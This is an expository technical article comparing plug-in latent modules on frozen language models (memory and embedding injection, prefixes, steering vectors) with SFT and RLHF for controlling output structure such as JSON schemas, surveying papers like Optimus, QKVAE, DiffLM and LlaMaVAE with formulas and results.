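# Controlling the structure of a frozen language model's output with plug-in latent modules, compared with SFT and RLHF

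## What output structure is and how it can be controlled

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its output structure is the form of that text rather than its content, such as its schema, layout, length or order of steps. Form matters most when another program has to process the text. For example, hospital software that requires a record with five named fields cannot use a paragraph containing the same five facts.

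Developers often get the form they want by asking for it in the prompt. When that is not reliable enough, they can retrain the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. They can also leave the weights unchanged (a frozen model) and attach a plug-in module, a removable component that feeds extra vectors (lists of numbers) into the computation. Removing the module restores the original model exactly. *DiffLM* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) favours the plug-in, arguing that retraining is expensive and might degrade a model's general capability. This argument combines several issues that are easier to judge separately, beginning with what "structure" means.

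### What people mean by structure

In the strictest sense, structure is a format that a program can check. Zhou and colleagues store most of their training data as JSON, a plain-text notation for records made of named fields. A record describing a software tool has four fields: the tool's name, its description, and the name and description of the interface through which other programs call it. They accept a generated record only if it contains every required field, which a few lines of code can check. This check would also accept an age of "purple", because it tests only whether the fields are present.

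Structure can also mean the form an explanation takes. Lambert's textbook on training methods, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), contrasts two answers to a question about sleeping better. One is a single sentence recommending a regular bedtime, less caffeine and a dark room. The other has headings, three numbered steps for tonight and a bulleted list of daily habits. An analogy would be another form. A script can count numbered items, but a person or another model has to judge whether the steps are in a sensible order or the analogy fits.

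The remaining sense of structure is the distribution of fields over a whole set of records, which is visible only across many outputs. Zhou and colleagues print sample rows in the style of Adult, a set of United States census records used for predicting income. In five rows from GReaT, an earlier method that fine-tunes the small language model GPT-2 on tables, all five people work for private employers and four come from the United States. Each row is well formed, but if half of the real people did not work for private employers, a table of a thousand such rows would have the wrong distribution of employers.

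Five rows are too few to show much, and we would expect a US census file to contain mostly Americans anyway, so whole columns give more useful evidence. For categorical columns, Zhou and colleagues use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between real and generated frequencies. If the real split is 60/40 and the generated split is 90/10, the distance is 0.3. For numerical columns, they use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the real and generated cumulative distributions.

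These senses call for different tools. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, survey methods that touch neither the weights nor the internal vectors and intervene only when the software picks the next token. One family, guided decoding, replaces the model's next-token distribution $P$ with an adjusted one:

$$P'(w_t \mid w_{<t}) \propto \mathcal{G}\big(P(w_t \mid w_{<t}),\, C\big)$$

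Here $w_t$ is the next token, $w_{<t}$ everything before it, $C$ the condition to satisfy and $\mathcal{G}$ the guidance function. For JSON, $\mathcal{G}$ can set the probability of every token that would break the grammar to zero. The output then parses unless it reaches its length limit. For hard formats, this masking is therefore an alternative to both retraining and plug-in modules, and it takes little compute. Masking helps much less with producing a good analogy, and it cannot make a column of ages follow the right distribution.

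### From token to text, and where vectors can enter

Nearly all current language models are transformers, the architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. The original transformer translated sentences and had two halves, but most language models keep only the half that generates text.

The model first looks up a learned vector, called an embedding, for each input token. Each embedding has 512 numbers in the original transformer and 4,096 in the Mistral model that Zhou and colleagues used. Two kinds of control can be applied at this step. Embedding injection takes a latent vector $z$, a list of numbers that encodes properties of a text, and adds a projection of it to the embedding of every input token. A soft prompt places new vectors in front of the input, as if they were tokens, though they match no word in the vocabulary. Training usually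 sets these vectors directly, with one set for each task. In DiffLM, a small network computes 64 of them from a latent vector $z$, so they can differ from one record to the next.

The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. At each layer every token has a hidden state, a vector that starts as the embedding and accumulates information from the context. The layer multiplies each hidden state by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Attention uses them to move information between tokens:

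$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. The product $QK^{\top}$ gives a score for every pair of tokens. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing so large that training stalls, and softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one. The output for a token is the average of the values, using those weights. A layer does this in parallel in several "heads". In a text generator, a mask stops each token from attending to later ones.

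Because of that mask, the keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows. The software can store them, in what engineers call the KV cache, and compute only the new token's vectors at each step. The cache is also a place to intervene. Memory injection gives the attention layers extra key-value pairs that no input token produced. For one query $q$ and one extra pair $(k_z, v_z)$, the formula above works out to

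$$\text{new output} = (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{old output} + \alpha\, v_z, \qquad \alpha = \frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_z/\sqrt{d_k}}}{e^{\,q\cdot k_z/\sqrt{d_k}} + \sum_j e^{\,q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}}}$$

where $j$ runs over the ordinary tokens. The influence $\alpha$ depends on the query, so the extra slot can matter a great deal for one token and hardly at all for the next. Embedding injection has no such selectivity at the point of entry: every token gets the same addition. A soft prompt also ends up as extra keys and values, since its vectors pass through every layer like tokens, but there the frozen weights compute the keys and values. Memory injection sets them directly.

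After attention comes a small feed-forward network (MLP) that processes each token separately. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, write out one full layer of a recent model:

$$Y = X + \mathrm{MHA}(\mathrm{LN}(X)), \qquad Z = Y + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(Y))$$

$X$ holds the incoming hidden states and $Z$ the outgoing ones, MHA is multi-head attention, and LN is layer normalisation, which rescales each vector. Both steps add their output to a running total. A steering vector is a fixed direction $\delta$ added to the same total, $h' = h + \delta$, to make a behaviour more or less likely. The later layers then process the sum.

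After the last layer, a matrix turns the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) adds its vectors just before this matrix, where they can only shift the token scores directly.

An intervention at the last layer can still reshape a whole answer, because each generated token becomes input for the next. Sinii and colleagues trained a single vector at the last layer of a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and found that it mainly raised the probability of opening the answer with the word "To". Appending "To" to each prompt without the vector raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain, so much of the apparent improvement in reasoning came from how the answer began. In a Llama model, the favoured opening was "Step" and the effect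 was weaker.

### Imitation and reward

Retraining needs an objective, a quantity to push up or down. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses imitation: trainers collect example outputs and raise their probability. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write this as a sum to maximise. With the sign turned round it is the SFT loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}}\;\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

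$\mathcal{D}$ is the set of examples, each a prompt $x$ with a desired output $y$. $|y|$ is the output's length in tokens, $y_t$ is its $t$-th token, and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before that. $P_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns, and $\theta$ is the set of parameters that training may change. The loss is a sum over tokens, so a missing bracket that makes a 300-token record unreadable accounts for just one of the 300 terms.

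Reinforcement learning (RL) instead samples complete outputs from the model and scores them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from people, at one remove. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the standard recipe, which turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. With a team of 40 contractors they first gathered demonstrations, for about 13,000 prompts, and ran SFT. Next they gathered rankings of competing outputs for 33,000 prompts and trained a reward model to predict which output a person would prefer. Finally they adjusted the language model to earn a high reward on 31,000 further prompts. The last step maximises

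$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a set of prompts, $\mathbb{E}$ an average, and $r(x,y)$ the reward for output $y$ to prompt $x$. $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, viewed as a distribution over whole outputs, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed copy from before, normally the SFT model. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from that copy. KL divergence measures the distance:

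$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the old model assigns two possible outputs probabilities of 50% each and the new one assigns them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.37.

The penalty is important for structure. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) points out that without it, the optimal model would produce only the few sequences with the highest reward. A reward that scores one output at a time cannot detect this lack of variety, because a model that printed the same valid record a thousand times would get the full reward each time. SFT does better here in principle, since its loss over many examples is lowest when the model's distribution matches that of the examples.

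RL with a checker takes the reward from a program. Lambert uses the usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and describes it as the newest of the three methods. The checker might be a JSON validator that returns 1 or 0. Sinii and colleagues, whose checker marked mathematics answers, give the update rule:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[a(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big], \qquad a(x,y) = r(x,y) - b(x)$$

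The baseline $b(x)$ is the average reward over several attempts at the same prompt. If 4 of 16 attempts parse, the baseline is 0.25, so training raises the probability of each valid record with weight 0.75 and lowers the probability of each broken one with weight 0.25. If all 16 parse, every weight is zero and the prompt adds nothing to the gradient. The SFT gradient contains the same $\nabla_\theta \log$ term, but it gives every example a weight of one and has no way to mark an output as bad.

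### Which numbers move

Neither objective fixes what $\theta$ is. It can be all of the model's weights, as in full fine-tuning. It can be a low-rank adaptation, LoRA for short. Hu and colleagues keep a weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and train two thin matrices beside it, so that the layer computes with

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d\times r$ and $A$ is $r\times k$, where the rank $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank of 8 gives about 65,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. LoRA counts as fine-tuning because the effective weights change. The parameters $\theta$ can also lie outside the model's weights, in a soft prompt, a set of steering vectors or the small network that turns $z$ into memory slots.

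| What moves | Imitation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights, in full or through LoRA | SFT | RLHF, RL with a checker |
| A plug-in module on a frozen model | A module trained on example outputs | The same module trained by RL |

In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) used one design for both cells of the bottom row: a small network that adds a correction to the hidden states after every layer and has about 0.05% as many parameters as the model. Trained by imitation on some 52,000 instruction examples, it won 11.34% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 11.49% for full SFT and 10.52% for the better of two LoRA settings. With standard errors of about half a point, these results are hard to tell apart. Trained by RL on school mathematics problems, a module of the same kind raised a small reasoning model's score from 10.2% to 84.7%,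 compared with 81.5% for LoRA. The starting score is oddly low for a model already trained to reason, and part of the gain may well come from learning to finish answers and present them in the form the scorer accepts.

The choice of objective and the choice of what to train are independent, but the modules are not interchangeable. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (Cai, Cao et al., 2026) held the objective constant and varied only what was trained. It trained models to imitate versions of themselves that RL had improved, using full fine-tuning, LoRA, or one fixed vector per layer. The vectors recovered over 85% of the improvement on most tasks. When the improved model differed more from the original, full fine-tuning did best, followed by LoRA and then the vectors. Fixed vectors also worked badly near the output layers, where little computation remains to adapt their constant effect to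 the context. Letting their strength vary by token improved results. Fixed vectors in late layers would probably struggle with nested JSON, which needs a brace at some positions and a comma at others.

Plug-in modules can also work without any training, an option the table leaves out. Wang and colleagues note that researchers can extract steering vectors from a model's own internal states. DiffLM trains its module by imitation, to reproduce real records, so it differs from SFT mainly in which parameters it updates.

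### The two costs

Controlling a model's output may weaken its general capabilities, such as answering questions, translating and writing code. Ouyang and colleagues called this kind of loss an "alignment tax" when RLHF lowered InstructGPT's scores on several public tests of reading, inference and translation.

A fair measurement has to test the model with the control on and again with it off, because plug-in modules and fine-tuning cause side effects at different times. Switching a plug-in module off restores the original model, so the off result is known in advance and any damage appears only while the module is on. Full fine-tuning cannot be switched off. Every later conversation runs on the changed weights, including those that never mention a schema, and any loss of earlier abilities (forgetting) remains until the old weights are reloaded. LoRA, introduced by Hu and colleagues, is easier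 to undo because subtracting $BA$ recovers $W_0$.

Testing DiffLM's claim requires comparing a retrained model with a frozen model whose module is on. Comparing them with the module off would make the module look better than it is, because it isn't affecting the output. Results with the module off matter to an operator who needs the structure for one request in ten and wants the other nine unaffected. Scores need careful checking in both conditions, because a scorer that looks for a bare letter may mark a correct answer wrong if the model now wraps it in JSON.

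The other drawback is reduced flexibility, meaning that it is harder to adjust the strength of a control, combine it with others, swap it, update it or remove it. Steering vectors seem easy to adjust, since multiplying one by 0.5 halves the change it makes to the model's activations, but the effect may not be halved after the later layers have processed it. Adding two vectors is just as easy, but their effects may not add up after those layers either.

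LoRA is a flexible way to retrain a model because its modules can be combined and take up little storage. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) devotes part of its review to mixing several modules. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues report that a module takes 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the full model, so a hundred customised versions need about 354 gigabytes of storage instead of 35 terabytes. However, once an operator has merged a module into the weights for speed, requests that need different modules are harder to batch together.

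Updating is harder for everyone because the underlying model changes too. Sinii and colleagues moved trained vectors between related models and measured how much of the benefit remained, with 100% being the benefit from vectors trained on the recipient model itself. Vectors from the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the instruction-tuned version 94% of that benefit. But vectors from the mathematics version of Qwen2.5-7B made the instruction-tuned model of that size perform worse than it did with no vectors.

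## Optimus: a latent vector as attention memory or as an added embedding

Memory injection and embedding injection go back to *OPTIMUS*, a sentence generator from Microsoft Research (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2020). OpenAI's GPT-2 chose each word from the words before it and had no variable for the whole sentence. Li, Gao and colleagues wanted a single vector to set properties such as tense, topic and sentiment before the first word appeared. This meant that a model that had only ever processed tokens would have to learn to use something that was not a token. The same problem applies to every plug-in latent since.

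### Compressing a sentence into a vector

Optimus is a variational autoencoder (VAE), made up of two networks trained together. The encoder maps a sentence $x$ to a probability distribution over latent vectors, $q_\phi(z\mid x)$, usually a bell curve in each dimension. The decoder is trained to reconstruct the sentence from a vector $z$ sampled from that distribution. Li and colleagues initialized the encoder from BERT, a 110-million-parameter model that encodes text but does not generate it, and the decoder from the 117-million-parameter GPT-2.

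Ideally, training would maximise $\log p_\theta(x)$, the log-probability of the sentence under the decoder. Computing it means averaging over every possible $z$, which is not feasible, so VAEs maximise a quantity that can never exceed it, the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

$$\log p_\theta(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z\mid x)}\big[\log p_\theta(x\mid z)\big] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

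The expectation measures reconstruction, or how much probability the decoder assigns to the original sentence given $z$. The KL divergence penalizes information in $z$ by comparing the encoder's distribution with a fixed prior $p(z)$, usually a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every dimension. In a dimension where the encoder outputs mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the penalty is $\tfrac12(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2)$. This is zero when the encoder's distribution matches the prior and about 0.82 when $\mu=1$ and $\sigma=0.5$.

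The KL term keeps the vectors of different sentences close together, with few gaps between them. A vector sampled from the prior, or taken from halfway between the vectors of two sentences, then has a good chance of decoding into a sensible sentence. An autoencoder without the KL term can copy its input well, but vectors it has not seen may not decode into sensible sentences.

The KL penalty can also make the latent useless. GPT-2 can already predict many words from the words before them, so early in training $z$ improves its predictions only a little but still adds to the loss. The easiest way to reduce the loss is for the encoder to output the prior for every sentence and for the decoder to ignore $z$. This is posterior collapse, which Li and colleagues call KL vanishing. It leaves an ordinary language model whose output doesn't change when $z$ is edited.

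They countered it in two ways. They multiplied the KL term by a weight $\beta$ and took it through ten cycles, each spending half its time at 0, a quarter rising to 1 and a quarter at 1, so that the decoder got used to a helpful $z$ before the price applied. They also set a threshold $\lambda$ below which reducing the KL of a dimension brought no further benefit. Their results on the Penn Treebank (PTB), a standard English corpus, depend heavily on that threshold:

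| Model | Perplexity (lower is better) | Information that $z$ carries about the sentence | KL term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier VAE with small recurrent networks | 101.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-2 without a latent | 24.23 | – | – |
| Optimus, $\lambda=0.05$ | 23.58 | 3.78 | 4.88 |
| Optimus, $\lambda=0.5$ | 26.69 | 7.64 | 15.72 |
| Optimus, $\lambda=1$ | 35.53 | 8.18 | 28.50 |

The small VAE collapsed completely. In Optimus, all 32 latent dimensions stayed active, and with $\lambda=0.5$ the encoder used 15.72 of the 16 units that the threshold left free. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 1 added little information and led to much higher perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word. A latent that carries more information about the sentence makes more of it controllable, but past some point fluency suffers.

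The vector mostly controlled a mixture of form and content. Li and colleagues took the difference between the vectors for "two soccer players are playing soccer" and "a girl makes a silly face" and added it to the vector for "a boy is taking a bath". The decoder wrote "two baseball players are at the baseball diamond". The subject became plural, which is a change of form, but the bath also disappeared, which is a change of content. None of the experiments involved a format like a JSON schema. The training sentences came from Wikipedia and had at most 64 tokens, and the researchers name control over longer text as a limitation.

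### Memory against embedding

Getting $z$ into GPT-2 was a separate problem, and Li and colleagues tried two solutions. In the memory scheme, a matrix $W_M$ turns $z$ into twelve vectors, one for each layer of GPT-2, and each layer attends to its vector as though it were an earlier token. In the embedding scheme, a smaller matrix $W_D$ turns $z$ into one vector and adds it to every token's embedding:

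$$h_{\mathrm{Mem}} = W_M z, \qquad h'_{\mathrm{Emb}} = h_{\mathrm{Emb}} + W_D z$$

Optimus trained each version, and a combination of both, for five passes over PTB and over Yelp, a collection of customer reviews with generally longer sentences. Memory had clearly lower reconstruction error per word than embedding on both corpora, and the combination ended slightly lower than memory alone. The paper shows this comparison only as learning curves, so the size of the gap is hard to state. The main experiments all use the combination.

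Optimus attributes the difference to memory giving every layer direct access to the latent, while the embedding scheme exposes it only at the input and output. That seems plausible, though later layers can still use whatever remains of the added vector in the residual stream. The comparison is also uneven because $W_M$ has twelve times as many weights as $W_D$. Reconstruction error measures how much information reaches the decoder, which is not quite the same as how well a user can steer the output.

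More important for plug-in modules, the decoder was not frozen. Li and colleagues describe injecting vectors into GPT-2 "without re-training it", but their list of decoder parameters includes GPT-2's own weights alongside $W_M$ and $W_D$, and training updates all of them, starting from pretrained GPT-2. The experiment therefore compares how quickly a decoder can learn to use each route while its weights adapt to the new input. DiffLM repeats the comparison with a frozen decoder.

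Optimus did freeze its weights in one later experiment. The researchers first fine-tuned the whole VAE on short Yelp reviews, then froze it and trained a small network to turn a positive or negative label into a suitable $z$. A classifier assigned the intended sentiment to 99.8% of the generated reviews, compared with 96.7% for the best earlier method. Training only the small network was enough at that stage because the decoder had already learned to use $z$.

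*Prefix-Tuning* (2021) provides related evidence from a language model that stays frozen throughout. It introduced trained vectors that every attention layer can attend to, and performance dropped significantly when these vectors were restricted to the embedding layer. The restricted version is a soft prompt, which differs from Optimus's embedding scheme, but direct access at every layer helped in both cases. Performance improved with more vectors up to about 200 for summarising and 10 for turning table data into text, then fell slightly.

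### What one slot does inside one layer

The effect of a memory slot on a single attention layer follows from the softmax. Take one token's query and let $s_j$ be its score for ordinary token $j$, with $s_z$ its score for the slot. Without the slot, token $j$ gets the weight $A_j = e^{s_j}/S$, where $S=\sum_j e^{s_j}$. The slot adds one term to the denominator:

$$A'_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{S+e^{s_z}} = (1-\alpha)\,A_j, \qquad \alpha = \frac{e^{s_z}}{S+e^{s_z}}$$

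Every ordinary weight is multiplied by $1-\alpha$, so their ratios don't change. The layer's output is therefore a weighted average of the old output and the injected value.

Suppose two tokens have attention scores of 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 2.72 and 1, so they get 73.1% and 26.9% of the attention. If we add a slot with score 2, whose exponential is 7.39, it gets $7.39/11.11$, or about 66.5%, and the tokens get 24.5% and 9.0%. The ratio between the tokens is still 2.72 to 1. With 99 more tokens of score 0, the same slot would get only about 6.7%. A fixed slot therefore tends to lose influence as the text grows, unless its key scores much higher than the tokens' keys.

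Embedding injection works differently in the first layer. Write $x_i$ for the embedding of token $i$, $u$ for the shared shift $W_D z$, and $H$ for the product of the query and key matrices, and leave out layer normalisation and scaling. The score of token $i$ for token $j$ becomes

$$(x_i+u)^\top H\,(x_j+u) = x_i^\top H x_j + u^\top H x_j + x_i^\top H u + u^\top H u$$

The last two terms are the same for every $j$, so they cancel in the softmax. The term $u^\top H x_j$ does not cancel, and it raises or lowers token $j$'s attention score by the same amount for every query token. Suppose two tokens have scores of 0 and 1, so the second gets 2.72 times as much attention as the first. If the term adds 2 to the first score and nothing to the second, the first token gets 2.72 times as much attention as the second. Each value also shifts by the same vector, and since the attention weights sum to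 one, the attention output shifts by that vector at every position.

Embedding injection, unlike a memory slot, can therefore reorder attention among the tokens in the first layer. Memory still transmitted the sentence better in Optimus, so what a single layer can do may not reliably predict performance.

### Keys for form and values for content

A slot's key determines how much attention it gets, and its value determines what it contributes. *Exploiting Inductive Bias in Transformers for Unsupervised Disentanglement of Syntax and Semantics* (Felhi, Le Roux and Seddah, 2022) separates these roles in a VAE called QKVAE, where one latent produces the keys and another, made of four vectors, produces the values. The goal was for the keys to encode syntax and the values to encode meaning, without labels for either.

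In the paper's example, four values stand for "child", "wear", "cloak" and "winter". One set of keys marks the child as the subject and the cloak as the object and gives winter no role, so the decoder produces "A child wears a cloak." Another set makes the cloak the subject of a passive sentence and includes winter, which gives "A cloak is worn, in winter, by a child." This is close to what users of structured output want, which is the same facts in a different form.

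Felhi and colleagues initialized QKVAE from the pretrained encoder-decoder model BART and then trained it, so it was not a frozen model. In early runs it had a form of posterior collapse, encoding sentences entirely in the meaning latent and leaving the syntax latent empty. Lowering the KL weight on the syntax latent did not fix this, but raising the weight on the meaning latent first, and only later on the syntax latent, did.

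To test the separation, they compared each sentence with a paraphrase and with an unrelated sentence of similar grammar. The meaning latent placed the sentence nearer its paraphrase in 89.2% of cases. The syntax latent did so in only 26.4%, so it usually grouped sentences by grammar. An earlier version of the model without separate keys and values scored 39.5% and 40.0% with its two best latents, so it barely separated meaning from syntax.

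They then combined the syntax latent of one sentence with the meaning latent of another. The top two levels of the output's grammatical tree matched those of the syntax source 68.2% of the time, compared with 40.3% for unrelated sentences. Meaning transferred less well. The outputs scored 0.35 for similarity to their meaning source, on a measure where true paraphrases scored 0.84 and unrelated sentences 0.14. When given the grammar of another sentence, the model turned "we have destroyed the 49th armored division" into "this military force will be destroyed", and "they took the lunch boxes ?" into "have you heard of some lunch ?" The form transfers reasonably well, but the facts change too much for the method to be used on hospital records.

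### What a prefix can make a frozen model do

A prefix is a set of extra vectors that every layer can attend to before the input. A memory slot made from $z$ is a prefix whose contents depend on $z$, and once $z$ is fixed, it is mathematically the same as any other prefix. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves layer by layer that a soft prompt is also equivalent to a prefix. In a text generator, vectors at the front of the input are unaffected by the text after them, so supplying their keys and values directly gives the same output, provided the text's tokens keep their position numbers. The proof fails for models like BERT, where the front positions can attend to the text.

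Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, derived the weighted average above and used it to show what a prefix cannot do. In a given layer, a prefix cannot change how attention divides among the content tokens. It can only scale that attention down and push the output towards a fixed set of directions, at most one per prefix vector. Fine-tuning, by contrast, can change the query, key and value matrices. They concluded that a prefix can bring out skills a frozen model already has, and combine some of them, but may not be able to teach it a new one.

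This was tested on very small transformers. One, with a single layer and a single attention head, had learned to sort ten digits into ascending order with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy. With a one-vector prefix instead, its accuracy was 0%, because the model still attended to the smallest digits first.

Another small model had trained on four tasks in equal proportion: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to each digit and adding two. With no indication of which task to do, it did each about a quarter of the time. A one-vector prefix could select any of the four with 90% to 98% accuracy, while accuracy on the other three fell to about zero. Petrov and colleagues argue that prefixes do not erase pretrained skills. The weights do retain those skills, but the unselected ones are unavailable while the prefix is on, which is a side effect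 if someone needs them.

In a 40-layer model trained on the same four tasks, a prefix of twelve vectors reached 93% accuracy on a combination absent from its training, sorting in ascending order and then adding one. It reached 1% on a task that required counting how often each digit occurred.

JSON, tables and numbered steps are common in language models' training text. If the toy results carry over, a prefix should be able to select these forms, but it would work less well for a notation that required operations the model never learned. Petrov and colleagues leave open how far their limits apply to large pretrained models.

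The one-layer argument certainly stops being exact after the first layer, as they show. The next layer computes its queries and keys from hidden states that the prefix has already shifted. Let $t_i$ be the original output of the first layer at token $i$, $\alpha_i$ the share of attention the prefix took there, and $\mu$ the prefix's value. Ignoring the feed-forward network and the residual connection, the next layer's score of token $i$ for token $j$ is proportional to

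$$(1-\alpha_i)(1-\alpha_j)\,t_i^\top H t_j + \alpha_i(1-\alpha_j)\,\mu^\top H t_j + \alpha_j(1-\alpha_i)\,t_i^\top H\mu + \alpha_i\alpha_j\,\mu^\top H\mu$$

The term $\mu^\top H t_j$ depends on token $j$, so the prefix can now redirect attention among the content tokens. The prefix still cannot change $H$, which determines how one token's content matches another's.

Being unable to change $H$ cannot fully explain the failures, however. Petrov and colleagues trained a LoRA module and a twelve-vector prefix with the same number of parameters on the counting task in a four-layer model. The LoRA module reached 92% accuracy, while the prefix scored 0%. They applied LoRA only to the feed-forward networks, so the query and key matrices did not change. The LoRA module transformed hidden states according to their content, which a few fixed slots apparently could not do.

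### Replies to the argument

*Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024), by the same researchers, qualifies this. It shows that there are weights with which a transformer can approximate any function from sequences to sequences, given a suitable prefix. The model's attention does not need to change, because its weights already suit the purpose. The result concerns specially chosen weights, so it does not establish that any ordinary language model is as flexible.

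Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) raise a more practical challenge in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*. They measured attention in large models and found that prefixes changed its pattern significantly but still performed badly. They attribute this to $\alpha$ itself. The prefix and input compete for the same total of attention, so if either is long, it leaves little for the other, as the 99 added tokens did in the example above. They instead take the prefix out of the softmax and add a term computed from the query, $\phi(q)^\top M$, where $M$ is a trained matrix and $\phi$ is a fixed function. The old output then keeps its full weight.

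They trained each method on one example per class in three classification tasks. With Llama 2 7B, a chat model from Meta, the accuracies were:

| Method | GoEmotions | DBpedia | BigBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix, 32 vectors | 5.6% | 61.3% | 21.3% |
| LoRA | 36.2% | 90.1% | 67.4% |
| Prefix moved outside the softmax | 45.2% | 92.7% | 71.2% |

On a smaller Qwen model, prefixes trailed LoRA by 6 to 9 points. One example per class is very little data, and full fine-tuning reached only 38.8% on BigBench with Llama, so the ranking might change with more data. The new term is also more expressive than a handful of slots, and the comparison cannot fully separate that advantage from the effect of removing the competition for attention. Freezing the model does not explain the prefixes' weaker results here, because the better method also left the model frozen.

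Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, reach a limit similar to Petrov's by a different argument. They treat a pretrained network as a Bayesian predictor, which assigns probabilities to the kinds of sequence it might be processing and updates them as it processes more of the input. A prompt or prefix serves as evidence that can shift probability among the possibilities that pretraining covered, but under Bayes' rule it cannot raise the probability of a possibility whose prior is zero. They conclude that some target tasks require tuning the weights.

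### Freezing most of the decoder

These limits apply to a frozen model even with the best possible vector, and finding a usable vector is a further problem. *LlaMaVAE* (Zhang, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023) applies Optimus's memory scheme to a much larger decoder, Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, with its hidden layers frozen. A sentence encoder, Sentence-T5, produces the distribution over $z$. A small network expands $z$ into 131,072 numbers, 128 for each of the 32 heads in each of the 32 layers. Each group of 128 serves as both the key and the value of an extra slot, so the same numbers determine how much attention the slot receives and what information it passes on, two roles that QKVAE separates.

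Most of LLaMA stayed frozen. Zhang and colleagues trained the encoder and the latent space throughout. During the first pass over the data, they also trained LLaMA's input embeddings and output layer, to add two special tokens and fit the output to the target corpus. With a vocabulary of 32,000 and embeddings of 4,096 numbers, those two matrices hold about 260 million weights. Removing the encoder and its slots would restore the original LLaMA only if someone had kept copies of the two matrices from before training.

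LlaMaVAE reconstructed unseen sentences better than Optimus. On BLEU, a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1, it scored 0.75 on Wikipedia sentences with the KL penalty at full weight, compared with 0.54 for Optimus. On WorldTree, a corpus of only 11,430 sentences, the scores were 0.53 and 0.10. The two models had different encoders and decoders, and LlaMaVAE's decoder was about sixty times larger, so the gap does not measure the effect of freezing. The results still show that a decoder with dozens of frozen layers can use a learned memory well.

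The latent also held some information about form. A simple classifier could predict a sentence's length category from its latent vector with 75.2% accuracy for LlaMaVAE and 55.8% for Optimus. With the KL penalty applied, accuracy fell to 60.6% and 33.8%. The penalty makes the latent space reliable to sample from, but it also removes some of the structural detail that a user might want to control.

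Wind (2026), in *Prometheus Mind*, had much more trouble with a frozen model. The aim was to let Qwen3-4B, a model with 36 layers, recall stored facts such as a user's profession, through modules that could be removed again. Four attempts to inject the facts failed:

- Adding averaged embeddings of the fact to the hidden states had no effect on the output.
- A trained projection from fact embeddings to hidden states converged in training, but the generated text ignored it.
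- Replacing hidden states near the last layer with fact embeddings made the model repeat one word endlessly.
- An injector trained from end to end was right on all its training facts and on none of the held-out ones.

Wind attributes the failures to injecting vectors unlike the hidden states that the frozen layers produce and had learned to process. The version that worked used memory injection, with one extra key-value pair in layer 35, present only while the model generated the first token of its answer. For the value, Wind took the answer word's row in the model's output matrix and scaled it up to the magnitude of a hidden state. That vector needed no training because the model already associated it with the word. This method produced the right answer for 7 of 8 held-out facts, while a learned value encoder got all 68 training facts right but none of the 8 held-out ones.

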